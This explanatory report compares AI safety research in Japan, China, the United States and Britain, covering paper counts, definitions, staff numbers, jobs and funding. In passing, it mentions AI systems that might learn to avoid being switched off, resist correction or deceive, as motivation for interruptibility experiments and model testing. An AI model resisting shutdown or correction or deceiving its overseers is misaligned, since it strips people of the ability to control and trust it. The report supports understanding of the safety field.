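# AI safety research in Japan, China and the West: who does it, who pays for it and where the jobs are

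## What it would mean for a country to neglect AI safety research

AI safety research is work on preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence. These harms range from a chatbot leaking private data to loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system. Most of the field began in the United States and Britain, and most of the organisations that pay people to work in it developed there too. Japan and China also have large AI research communities, and for about a decade people in the field have worried that safety gets too little attention in both.

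An early statement of the worry is a July 2016 comment on LessWrong, an internet forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. The comment was a reply to *Earning money with/for work in AI safety* (2016), in which Richard Möhn, a computer science graduate living in Kagoshima, in the far south of Japan, asked for help finding paid work. The commenter observed that most AI safety research was happening in the West, meaning roughly North America and Europe. The commenter wrote that this implied more jobs there, but that it might also mean Japan and China were neglecting the subject, and asked Möhn how the field looked from Japan.

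Möhn had practical reasons to care. He was living on savings as a research student at Kagoshima University, a status that in Japan doesn't lead to a master's degree or a doctorate, and his place would end in March 2017. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, listed job openings, but all of them required him to move and to have more experience than he had, or a different kind.

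He answered that not much was going on in Japan. He knew of one philosopher, Naozumi Mitani of Shinshu University in Nagano, who had taught a course on *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about machines that surpass human intelligence. A centre for applied philosophy and ethics at Kyoto University had some interest in the effects of AI. His supervisor was becoming more interested in the subject and had found two recent technical papers, *Safely Interruptible Agents* and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, through Japanese websites without Möhn's help. A quick web search turned up nothing else.

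This is weak evidence about a whole country. Möhn had come to machine learning only that spring, spoke little Japanese and worked far from Tokyo, so he could have missed a lot. His account of the language problem is probably stronger evidence, because he met the problem every day. Most students around him knew too little English to follow the safety literature. The professors could read it, but he guessed that few were inclined or able to change their research focus.

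One person advised Möhn to earn money while practising mathematics, or to take a doctorate, and to plan on moving in two or three years. Among dozens of AI researchers in the wider network, that person could think of no one who had come to be taken very seriously while working apart from other leading people. Others suggested that he build the field in Japan by translating the literature into Japanese, or by trying to win over Japanese researchers if many were able and willing to contribute. They also suggested that sending several qualified people to the West might achieve more than he could alone. Möhn asked why he should send them there, and supposed the hope was that they would learn and come back.

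He stayed in Kagoshima. *I'm leaving AI alignment* (Möhn, 2020) describes his next four years working on alignment, the part of safety research that tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Paul Christiano, a well-known American alignment researcher, funded him for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. Two grant funds then turned him down, and he knew of no alignment organisation that would employ him remotely. He gave up in March 2020, partly because of distance. He did not run into researchers day to day, and he would not move because of his family. He also blamed his thin training in mathematics and machine learning, which would have held him back in California as well.

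### A fact and two inferences

The 2016 remark makes three claims. One is that most safety research happens in the West. Anyone can test this by counting papers, people or money, but the result will depend on what they count as safety research.

It is fairly safe to infer that the jobs are therefore in the West, assuming that institutions pay for most of the research and want their staff on site. Möhn's search is consistent with both assumptions. The inference would be weaker if institutions hired remotely or if safety work were done under another name. One reply to him mentioned that Toyota seemed interested in software that engineers can prove correct, a kind of safety work he would not have found on any list of AI safety jobs. A larger number of jobs also does not make any one of them easier to get. Möhn narrowly missed a place on a summer programme at the Machine Intelligence Research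 Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety organisation in Berkeley, and others were presumably competing for it too.

The inference that Japan and China neglect AI safety research is much weaker, and the commenter wrote only that they "might". A country's small share of the world's research does not show that it does too little. Research results are also mostly public, so a country can use findings it did not produce, at least if its researchers can read them.

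In 2016, hardly anyone in any country was working on the most extreme risks from AI. Bayesian Investor's *The AI Safety Landscape* (2016) recalled that two and a half years earlier Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, had been complaining that virtually nobody outside it worked on existential risks from AI, meaning risks of human extinction or something comparably final. The post found his complaint somewhat plausible. A country with one philosophy course and one curious supervisor was behind, but the whole field was very small.

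### Three senses of "neglected"

Judging whether a country neglects AI safety research requires knowing where the research is done and deciding how much would be enough, and people mean at least three things by "enough". A country may neglect safety research in total, if few people there do it or little money goes into it. It may neglect safety as a share of its AI research, if it puts a smaller part of its effort into safety than other countries do. Or it may neglect safety at the margin, if one more researcher or grant there would achieve more than usual.

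A hypothetical country has 20,000 AI researchers, 400 of whom work on safety. If most countries have fewer safety researchers, this one does not neglect safety in total. But the 400 are only 2 per cent of its AI researchers, so if the usual figure elsewhere is 4 per cent, it neglects safety as a share of its research. Neither number shows how much one more safety researcher would add. If all 400 test image-recognition software for the same few faults, another tester would add almost nothing, while the first person to work on loss of control might add a great deal.

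People who choose problems by how neglected they are often reason that the fewer researchers there are, the more the next one adds. In a simple model, the value of research grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers, *S*, so one more person adds about 1/*S*. The argument for staying in Kagoshima is, in effect, that under this model a newcomer to a group of 5 would contribute some ninety times as much as a newcomer to a group of 500.

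The argument for moving is that the model does not hold for very small groups. Someone working alone has nobody to check their work and no senior colleague whom funders trust to vouch for them. Möhn could not even chat about AI safety at lunch, because he spoke too little Japanese and the students spoke too little English. If each of the first several researchers makes the others more productive, returns rise before they fall, and adding just one researcher to a place with almost none can be a poor choice. Safety would then be neglected there in total but not at the margin, unless there was money for a whole group at once.

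Möhn's four years fit the second picture better, though he is one person and had other handicaps. *Case for funding AI safety in Japan*, a 2026 forum post, describes more recent cases like his, in which people come to Japan from overseas, do independent safety research for six months, find that they cannot get funding and leave the field. Its author knows roughly a dozen such people. But they all ran out of money, so their departures are weak evidence of how a paid researcher would fare. The post argues that Japan now has volunteers who would like to do safety work full-time, and that additional salaries would let them. That could be true whatever Japan's total or share is.

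### What counts as safety research

Every such figure also depends on how broadly one defines the field. Defined narrowly, safety research deals with advanced general-purpose systems and catastrophic risks. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* uses this definition, on the grounds that such research is more neglected and more important than the rest. The sums it reports are small by the AI industry's standards. It cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020.

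The broad sense adds robustness (whether a system keeps working when its inputs are unusual or hostile), bias, privacy and security. Möhn's experiments at Kagoshima were safety research in the narrow sense, on a tiny scale. He interrupted reinforcement learners, programs that learn from rewards, to see whether the interruptions changed what they learned to do. Such work is motivated by the worry that an advanced system might learn to avoid being switched off. A study of whether face-recognition software makes more mistakes with some ethnic groups is safety research only in the broad sense. A country could have hundreds of people working on such problems and nobody working on loss of control, and you couldn't tell from a single count of "AI safety researchers".

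English usage is not settled either. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) objects that technical and policy circles use "safety" and "security" interchangeably or inconsistently. It gives the example of the International AI Safety Report, a large expert review, which counts preventing malicious use as part of safety. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explains that "safety" ordinarily concerns things that may be faulty in themselves, such as aircraft, while "security" implies an adversary.

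Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security, and readers have to work out from the context which one a writer means. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, found that this often blurs the types of extreme risk under discussion. Some translators write "safety/security" where the context doesn't make the meaning clear.

The ambiguity goes beyond translation, because the Chinese state uses *anquan* to cover things that few Western safety researchers would regard as their subject. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, leads on AI controls and standards. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) places it directly under the Communist Party's propaganda department. One Chinese technical standard for testing what generative AI produces covers bias, privacy violations and political control of the content. An early draft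 also mentioned long-term risks, including deception by AI systems and the production of biological weapons. When officials began turning the document into a more authoritative national standard, their first draft omitted those risks.

A Chinese figure for "AI safety" papers or spending may therefore include censorship and ordinary cybersecurity, and readers who take the term in its narrow sense will overestimate how much China does about catastrophic risk. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and dismiss everything called *anquan* as censorship. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, and some of the country's more senior policy figures have since taken it up. By that dating, the 2016 commenter was writing just before the Chinese discussion began, or at its very start.

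Some of those figures now back CnAISDA, China's counterpart to an AI safety institute. An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests AI models or writes guidance on their risks. Prominent figures in CnAISDA include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Britain's institute renamed itself the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kadoi reported in *How can we promote AI alignment in Japan?* that several bodies, including Japan's institute, did not exist when Möhn gave his answer.

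### Who builds the models

How much a country's neglect of safety research matters depends partly on what AI it builds. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Since 2023 the most capable models have all come from the United States, according to an index kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

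The leading Chinese models are mostly open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters, run the model on their own machines and alter it. The best American models are closed, and customers can use them only through the developer's service. By several measures, the gap between the two is shrinking. Britain's institute, in a study reported by NDTV, judged leading Chinese open-weight models to be four to seven months behind closed frontier models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On 3 December 2026, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's open-weight model Ergo 177 days behind.

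These scores measure general ability, and the gap may be wider in the abilities that worry safety researchers most. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). His company competes with Chinese developers, which is a reason for some caution about his estimate.

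Japan has no frontier developer, so neglecting safety research would have different consequences there than in China. If Chinese companies neglect safety, this affects everyone who downloads their models, and a developer cannot recall weights once people have copied them. Japan would become less able to judge systems built by others, and the world would lose whatever Japan's researchers might have discovered. Some of the paid work in Tokyo already involves judging such systems. *AI safety in Japan has deeper problems than capital*, a 2026 post by a research engineer at a governance start-up there, mentions the firm's contract with Japan's AI Safety Institute and the Cabinet Office. The firm is building an environment for evaluating frontier models, and the engineer expects future ones to resemble Anthropic's Mythos.

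## Counts of AI safety papers by country

Papers are the easiest part of a country's safety research to count. The largest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. ETO trained a machine-learning model to pick out the AI safety papers in its archive of hundreds of millions of academic articles.

The model uses a very broad definition of AI safety. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* explains that the term has no authoritative definition, so ETO tried to capture everything close to the topic, including security. An earlier ETO post, *The state of global AI safety research*, lists some prominent themes: data poisoning (corrupting the material a model learns from), algorithmic fairness, gender bias, explainable machine learning, and methods for detecting inputs unlike anything in a model's training data. All of these are safety research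 in the broad sense, but none is mainly about loss of control. The model also includes some papers unrelated to safety, so ETO treats its totals as estimates.

By this definition, researchers published about 45,000 safety papers between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2 per cent of all AI research. Thirty per cent had an author at an American organisation, 18 per cent at a European one and 12 per cent at a Chinese one. A paper with authors in two places counts for both. The American lead was larger among top-cited papers, which ETO defines as the most-cited tenth of each year's papers. Of these, 44 per cent were American, 18 per cent Chinese and 17 per cent European.

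The 2016 commenter's claim that most safety research happens in the West is roughly right. At most 48 per cent of the papers had an American or European author, and Canada, which ranked fifth, adds a little. That is only about half, but ETO has no author affiliations for some papers, and counting them in the total lowers every country's share.

Japan was not in the top five for those years. ETO's *AI safety* page, which covers 2019 to 2024, ranks Japan tenth of ten countries, with 931 papers. The United States had 11,829, China 6,772, Germany 2,588 and Britain 2,471. ETO rounds Japan's share to 2 per cent, but its figures for the larger countries imply a world total of about 56,000 papers, which puts Japan's share nearer 1.7 per cent. Japan's yearly output grew by 130 per cent over the period, about as fast as Germany's or Britain's, compared with 66 per cent for the United States and 365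 per cent for China.

Japan produces about 150 AI safety papers a year by ETO's count, far more than Möhn's web search would have suggested in 2016. But Möhn was looking for a narrower kind of safety research, which ETO does not count separately.

### Why the American share fell

ETO has published three sets of figures, each covering six years and each starting a year later than the last.

| Years | Safety papers (approx.) | US share | Chinese share | US share of top-cited | Chinese share of top-cited |
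|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
| 2018–2023 | 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
| 2019–2024 | 56,000 | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% |

The table shows the American share of the field nearly halving in two years, but part of that fall probably comes from a change in how ETO picks out safety papers or assigns authors to countries. The earlier editions give American totals of 12,000 papers (40 per cent of 30,000) and then 13,500 (30 per cent of 45,000), but the figure for 2019 to 2024 is only 11,829. Each new edition drops an early year and adds a recent one, so the American total should have risen each time if American output was growing, as ETO's own growth figure indicates.

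When ETO published the data for 2018 to 2023, it commented that American authors had dropped a couple of percentage points relative to European ones, and that the difference might mean nothing because the numbers were fuzzy. But the published American share of top-cited papers had fallen by 14 points, from 58% to 44%, while the European share had risen from 15% to 17%. ETO may have been comparing the new shares with a recalculated version of the old ones, which would explain the comment. Either way, comparing countries within one edition is safer than comparing one country across editions.

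### Safety as a share of each country's AI research

A standard way to measure whether a country neglects safety as a share of its AI research is relative specialisation:

relative specialisation = (country's share of the world's safety papers) ÷ (country's share of the world's AI papers)

A country that produces 10 per cent of all AI papers and 10 per cent of all safety papers scores 1. A score of 0.5 means safety's share of the country's AI research is half its share of the world's.

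ETO's safety page supplies the numerator. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) supplies the denominator, each country's share of AI papers at intervals. The American share fell from 18.5 per cent in 2020 to 12 per cent in 2025. Japan's fell from 3.5 to 3.1 per cent over the same period, after being nearly 9 per cent in 2000. China's rose from 17 per cent in 2015 to about 36 per cent in 2025. Since ETO's data run from 2019 to 2024, each country's share for that period should lie between these end points.

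| Country | Share of safety papers, 2019–2024 | Share of all AI papers | Relative specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 21% | 12–18.5% | 1.1–1.7 |
| China | 12% | 17–36% | 0.3–0.7 |
| Japan | 1.7% | 3.1–3.5% | 0.5 |

On these figures, safety makes up a larger share of AI research in the United States than the world average, and a smaller share in China and Japan. If about 2 per cent of AI papers worldwide are about safety, then around 1 per cent of Japanese AI papers are.

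The score's numerator and denominator come from different archives, which matters most for China. ETO counts only papers with English titles and abstracts. If the other archive includes papers that exist only in Chinese, they raise China's share of AI research but not its share of safety research, so its score comes out too low. ETO has also made the comparison within its own archive, using English-language papers for both shares, and still found Chinese authors less common in safety than in AI research overall or in other branches of AI. China's score is therefore probably below 1, but 0.3 could easily be too low.

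ETO has published no such check for Japan. It found 931 Japanese safety papers, and Japan would have needed about 1,760 to score 1 at its 2025 share of AI research. For Japan's true score to be 1, ETO would have to have missed almost half of the country's safety papers. It certainly missed some, because its count leaves out papers written only in Japanese, as it does those written only in Chinese, and papers with no known country. Möhn's experience of the language barrier at Kagoshima suggests that Japanese-only work could be a real part of the total.

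Papers with no known country don't affect a direct comparison between Japan and the United States, as long as they make up the same share of each country's papers. Per AI paper published, Japan produces between 30 and 41 per cent as many safety papers as the United States. It would take a lot of missing Japanese-language work to close that gap.

All these counts use the broad definition, and a country's rank can change considerably with the topic. In ETO's count, China has almost three times as many papers as Britain. *Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of research on AI bias, puts Britain ahead of China. The United States contributed to 389 of the papers it covers and Britain to 79, while Chinese researchers made 1.5 per cent of the contributions to work on general fairness. The study suggests that Chinese researchers lean towards technical and generative AI. China's low count may therefore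 partly reflect a lack of interest in fairness, which is weak evidence of how much its researchers work on catastrophic risk.

China does better in research on governing AI. *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (2025) sorted this research by the type of AI system it dealt with, and ranked the United States first overall, China second and Britain third. China and the United States had seven papers each on systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits. The study found 75 papers on systems that manipulate people without their noticing, of which 11 were American, nine Chinese and two Japanese. With numbers this small, one active research group could change a country's rank.

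### Citations as a measure of quality

Paper counts don't account for quality, so citations are often used as well. By that measure, Chinese safety research looks better than its low specialisation score would suggest. Among safety papers from 2019 to 2024, 13.9 per cent of American ones were in the top-cited tenth, compared with 13.5 per cent of Chinese ones and 12.7 per cent of British ones. Tsinghua University in Beijing had 145 top-cited papers, more than any other organisation in the world. Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh came second with 126, but those papers had more than twice as many citations each.

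Japan is not among the ten countries with the most top-cited papers. South Korea is tenth with 99, so Japan has at most 99, or 10.6 per cent of its 931 safety papers. The world average is 10 per cent, because top-cited papers are defined as the most-cited tenth, so Japan may be about average or well below it. Singapore published fewer safety papers than Japan, too few to reach the top ten by volume, but 165 of them were top-cited, which is at least one in six.

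Citations also depend on who knows the authors. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026), an analysis of nearly two million AI papers, found that between 2017 and 2021 the United States had significant collaborations with 46 countries, and China with 17, mostly neighbours and allies. American researchers therefore have more colleagues abroad who are likely to read and cite their papers. If this affects citation counts much, the near-tie between American and Chinese papers somewhat understates the quality of the Chinese ones.

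The link between citations and preventing harm is less clear. Safety papers from 2018 to 2023 in ETO's data averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI papers overall. A survey of explainable machine learning may collect hundreds because people in many fields need a source on the subject. An experiment on whether a model resists being switched off has far fewer readers, at least until models that might resist are widely used.

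### China's frontier safety papers

Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, keeps a much narrower count. According to *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), its database covers papers and preprints (papers that researchers put online before peer review) to which Chinese authors contributed substantially. The research must be about frontier models. Concordia uses the term mostly for large general-purpose models, but also includes AI models for scientific research because some of them could help people make weapons.

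Concordia excludes papers on autonomous weapons, data security, the physical security of data centres and the protection of model weights from theft, all of which the word *anquan* would cover. It counts papers on the use of AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons, and on whether models withstand deliberate attempts to make them misbehave. These rules keep most work on censorship and ordinary cybersecurity out of the count.

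The rules also exclude many papers on smaller models, as Concordia acknowledges, and this distorts the count in places. Concordia found little Chinese work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and said one reason was that much of this work uses models too small to qualify. A study of how a small language model stores false beliefs may be useful safety work and still not be counted.

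Concordia AI found an average of six Chinese AI safety papers a month in the seven months from April 2023, and nearly 15 a month in the following six months. The 2026 edition of its report, announced on 14 July in its newsletter *AI Safety in China*, counted around 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The report also found that most of the main research groups were at universities.

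That is almost a fourfold rise in two years. But this figure compares a six-month average with single months, which can be unusually busy, for instance around a conference deadline. Some of the rise may also come from researchers who used to test small models and moved to large ones as good open-weight models became available. Their earlier papers would not have counted, so the number would rise even if they did no more safety work than before. Still, neither effect seems likely to account for most of the increase.

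ETO's definition is much broader than Concordia's. ETO counted 6,772 Chinese papers over six years, an average of 94 a month. Concordia counted fewer than 15 a month in early 2024, near the end of that period, when ETO's monthly figure must have been well above its average. So at least five out of six papers that ETO would call Chinese AI safety research were outside Concordia's definition, and probably more.

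Which papers count as Chinese is also debatable. ETO goes by where an author's organisation is. Concordia's 2024 list of key research groups included one at ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, whose safety research came from staff in the United States. It makes sense to count that work as American when looking at where the jobs are, but as Chinese when judging what Chinese companies care about.

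### Growth in safety papers and growth in AI papers

ETO's worldwide count of AI safety papers rose by 312 per cent between 2018 and 2023, partly because AI research as a whole was growing. Safety still made up only about 2 per cent of AI research in 2023.

Safety's share of papers has risen much more at the leading conferences. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified the papers accepted at a set of mainstream AI venues and three AI ethics venues. It found 34 safety papers in 2020, or 0.5 per cent of the total, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 per cent. The number of safety papers grew 38-fold but their share grew only about 13-fold, because these venues accepted about three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020. The study's definition of safety is narrower than ETO's because it counts ethics separately. Ethics papers stayed between 5 and 7 per cent of the total throughout.

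Concordia's monthly figures don't include a total for all Chinese research on large models. If that total also grew fourfold between early 2024 and April 2026, safety's share of it has not grown. The figures are good evidence that more people in China are doing safety research, which is relevant to how neglected the field is in absolute terms, but much weaker evidence that Chinese AI research has shifted towards safety.

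### Chinese and Western volume

Nobody seems to count Western papers by Concordia's rules. The closest is an estimate by Nathan Labenz, an American podcast host who spent two weeks in China in July 2026. In Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, he estimated that China produces 50 to 60 frontier safety papers a month and that the United States, or the English-speaking countries more broadly, produces 50 to a few hundred. He concluded that the West was ahead by some multiple, but not by a factor of ten.

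Labenz got the Western figure by asking AI chatbots, including Anthropic's Claude. Each replied that the answer depended on what he wanted to count, then gave a rough range. The figure isn't based on a list of papers or a rule for what to include, so nobody can check it or be sure that it covers the same kind of work as Concordia's database. The range is also so wide that China had already caught up by April 2026 if the low end is right, while the West publishes more than five times as many papers as China if the true figure is 300 a month. Labenz called paper counts a poor measure and offered the figure only as a rough point of comparison.

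The conference data give some reason to doubt the low end of the range. *Whose Safety?* counts 1,282 safety papers, or 107 a month, from all countries together. If the English-speaking countries produced only 50 a month, authors elsewhere would have to have written more than half of the conference papers, and the English-speaking countries would have to produce hardly any safety papers beyond those the conferences accepted. Preprints alone make that unlikely. But the study may define safety more broadly than Concordia does, so this is only a reason to lean towards the middle or top of the range.

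China publishes about three times as many AI papers as the United States, so if the two countries published equal numbers of safety papers, safety would make up about a third as large a share of AI papers in China as in the United States.

Some other datasets are no help with Japan or China, because their compilers started from lists of mostly Western organisations. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) enlarged an existing collection of safety papers with work from 35 labs and some individual authors. Its sources include Anthropic, DeepMind, the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco and Britain's AI Security Institute. This is a sensible way to find papers that everyone in the field would recognise as safety research, and it suits a study of how safety and ethics researchers differ. But it will miss Japanese groups that are unknown in Berkeley and London. If someone used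 the collection to compare countries, Asia would appear to neglect safety partly because of how the compilers chose their sources.

### Work inside companies

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) examined 1,272 papers on generative AI from companies and 3,140 from universities, most of them American institutions, published from January 2020 to March 2025. The companies' safety papers were mainly about testing and aligning models. They contained little about problems that appear once a model is in use, though companies are the ones with the records of what users do.

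ETO's ranking of companies shows how much safety research these counts can miss. Microsoft had 326 safety papers between 2019 and 2024, IBM 241 and the Chinese company Tencent 162. Robert Bosch, a German maker of car parts and power tools, is eighth with 93. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is in the top ten, although both employ teams of safety researchers.

Part of the reason is that ETO counts academic articles and leaves out research that is not public. Developers publish many of their safety tests in system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards. A system card can run to more than a hundred pages and take dozens of people weeks of work, but it adds at most one paper to the count. Unpublished tests add nothing. This probably lowers the American total more than the Chinese one, because the developers with the biggest safety teams are American. A Chinese developer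 with no safety papers may still be doing safety work that it doesn't publish.

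## Safety jobs and funding in the United States and Britain

Staff numbers reflect some of the work that paper counts miss, such as tests of unreleased models whose results are never published. They are also direct evidence about the 2016 commenter's guess that the West had more of the jobs.

The latest broad count of the field, from September 2025, found about 1,100 people working full-time on AI safety, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 of them worked in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The compiler found the organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many full-time staff worked on safety. For some large companies, the compiler based the estimate partly on the safety teams' publications.

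The technical list covers 620 active staff. About 250 of them work for organisations with head offices in the San Francisco Bay Area and about 120 for organisations with head offices in London, together roughly 60 per cent of the total. The only Chinese group on the technical list is Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, which has ten people. Another 35 people work at four Chinese policy organisations. No Japanese organisation of either kind is listed.

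The zero for Japan is certainly wrong, because the count includes the British, American and Chinese safety institutes but omits the Japanese one. It also misses a lot in China, since ten people at Peking University did not write all of the about 36 papers that Concordia counted for June 2025. Professors and doctoral students at Chinese universities can work on safety alongside other subjects without holding a dedicated safety post. The count is therefore better evidence of where those posts are than of where the research is done.

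The count also has errors for Western organisations. It lists ten technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, though someone who works there put the number at about 18. It lists 25 people at a Cambridge research centre, of whom perhaps a quarter work on the risks of very advanced AI. Apart Research, which runs research events and fellowships, is on the technical list twice, once with ten staff and once with 40. The errors partly cancel out, and none is large enough to change the finding that the dedicated posts are mostly in California and London.

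### Safety teams at the large developers

OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London. The 2025 count found 105 safety staff at the three companies, including 20 who work on governance. Six months later, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson reached a much higher number in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026). According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of her column, her total was roughly 373 safety staff out of more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 per cent. About 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI, while xAI reportedly had two or three.

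The 2025 count lists 25 people at OpenAI, an eighth of Olson's figure. Some of the difference may be due to hiring, but most of it probably comes from different definitions of safety work. Olson did not say how she counted, and a company's "safety" staff can include people who deal with abusive users as well as people who study whether a model might resist correction. Her figure of 373 is therefore probably too high as an estimate of how many people at these companies work on loss of control.

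How a company divides its computing power is another measure of its priorities. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate covers one week at one company, and Anthropic decided what counted as safety.

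Judging by both figures, safety appears to be a small part of the work even at the companies with the largest safety teams. Many people would say that a Chinese or Japanese company with 3 per cent of its staff on safety was neglecting the subject, but it would be doing about as much as its American competitors.

### Vacancies

80,000 Hours, a careers charity that began in Britain, runs a job board that many people in the field use. It posted an average of 63 AI-related jobs a month in 2023, 105 a month in 2024 and a record number in January 2025, according to the charity's *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025). The analysis sorts the vacancies by type of employer, skill and experience, but not by city.

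Even a count by city would partly reflect which employers the compilers know. Non-profits posted the most jobs over the two years, which 80,000 Hours acknowledged could reflect its own position as a non-profit that works closely with others. It also got better at finding jobs over time, so some of the recorded growth may not be real. The board would be unlikely to list a software-verification job at Toyota that was advertised in Japanese.

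Individual listings give some idea of where the jobs are. In September 2026 the Effective Altruism opportunities board listed a job at the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that works on international cooperation. The successful candidate could choose to work in London, for £89,710 to £110,531 a year, or San Francisco, for $128,008 to $157,718. Other safety jobs on the board were in Montreal, in Brussels and at an American national laboratory in Washington state. The Brussels job was at the European Union's AI Office, which had about 50 people working on safety and governance in the 2025 count. Brussels has these jobs because the EU created a regulator, which shows that a government can bring safety jobs to a city with no frontier developer.

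Most of the vacancies that 80,000 Hours found were for people with one to nine years' experience, and few were open to beginners. Employers also told the charity that they would love to hire people with many years or decades of experience. They often don't advertise such posts, and a researcher in Japan would have to hear about the unadvertised ones from someone.

### Who pays

Companies pay their own safety teams. Non-profits and independent researchers get most of their money from a few donors, by far the largest of which is Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025,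 and it expected to exceed $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, seven times Toby Ord's upper estimate of worldwide spending in 2020.

The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) compares Coefficient with the other donors. Its figures are best guesses from public information, and they include some money twice because one funder gives to another.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
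|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1bn | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | 2 |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m | 8 |

The bulletin's figure for Coefficient in 2025 is about $50 million higher than Coefficient's own, probably because the two define AI safety differently. The expected total for 2026, including the smaller funders, is about $1.8 billion. Coefficient's share would fall from roughly three-quarters in 2025 to a little over half, though the forecasts for Longview and the OpenAI Foundation are extrapolated from part of a year.

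$1.8 billion is about $1.6 million for each of the 1,100 people in the 2025 count. This overstates annual pay per person, because the field has grown since then and the grants also fund computing and often cover several years. Still, it suggests that money has grown faster than the number of people funders want to support. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its main constraint is its own staff's time.

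Despite this funding, some people in Japan run out of money after six months, partly because of the size of the grants. Coefficient has approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research in Berkeley, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. According to the bulletin, two funds are aimed at individuals and new projects: the Long-Term Future Fund, with about $3 million, and BlueDot Impact, with an expected $4 million. Together they have about 0.4 per cent of the expected total. Other funders also take applications from individuals, but a lone researcher in Kagoshima is still applying for a kind of grant that makes up very little of the new money.

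The British government is the other big funder. Its June 2025 spending review gave the AI Security Institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October 2026. The institute had 50 technical staff in the 2025 count. It has since grown to more than 100 and has tested over 30 advanced models, according to DSIT, the government department that runs it. In a recent hiring round, the institute expected most offers to be between £65,000 and £145,000 a year.

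### Why the jobs cluster

A researcher who wants to study a closed model before its release needs the developer's permission, and the simplest way to get it is to work for the developer. Developers want such staff in the office, partly for secrecy and partly because safety researchers need to talk to the people who train the models. Outside testers may also have to move nearby. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several independent organisations at the company, with the same sort of access to systems and data as its own risk assessors have. The evaluators could presumably do some of that work by video call from Tokyo, but the word "embed" suggests that they will do much of it on site.

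Open-weight models weaken this part of the explanation, because anyone with enough computing power can study their internals. A good deal of interpretability research could therefore move to Tokyo or Beijing now. If access to models were the only reason for the clustering, it should have begun to decrease by now.

Donors are another reason. Coefficient Giving usually finds its grantees through its own research rather than through applications, so its staff have to know of someone before they can consider them. It has also been deciding faster, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute 12 days after their first conversation. Tsimerman has a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, so a grantmaker could find out how good he was in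 an afternoon. To assess an unknown engineer in Kyoto, a grantmaker has to read her work closely or ask someone who knows her. There are only a few dozen AI safety grantmakers, and most of the people they can ask are in Berkeley, San Francisco or London.

Fellowships are the usual way into technical safety research. MATS, one of the best known, places newcomers with experienced researchers for several months of supervised work, mostly in Berkeley and London. It reports that 80 per cent of those who took part before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, and that 10 per cent founded organisations in the field. The 80 per cent figure is evidence of where the field finds its staff, but it overstates what the programme itself achieved, because MATS chose many of these people for the promise they already showed. Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, grew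 out of MATS and had 19 technical staff by 2025.

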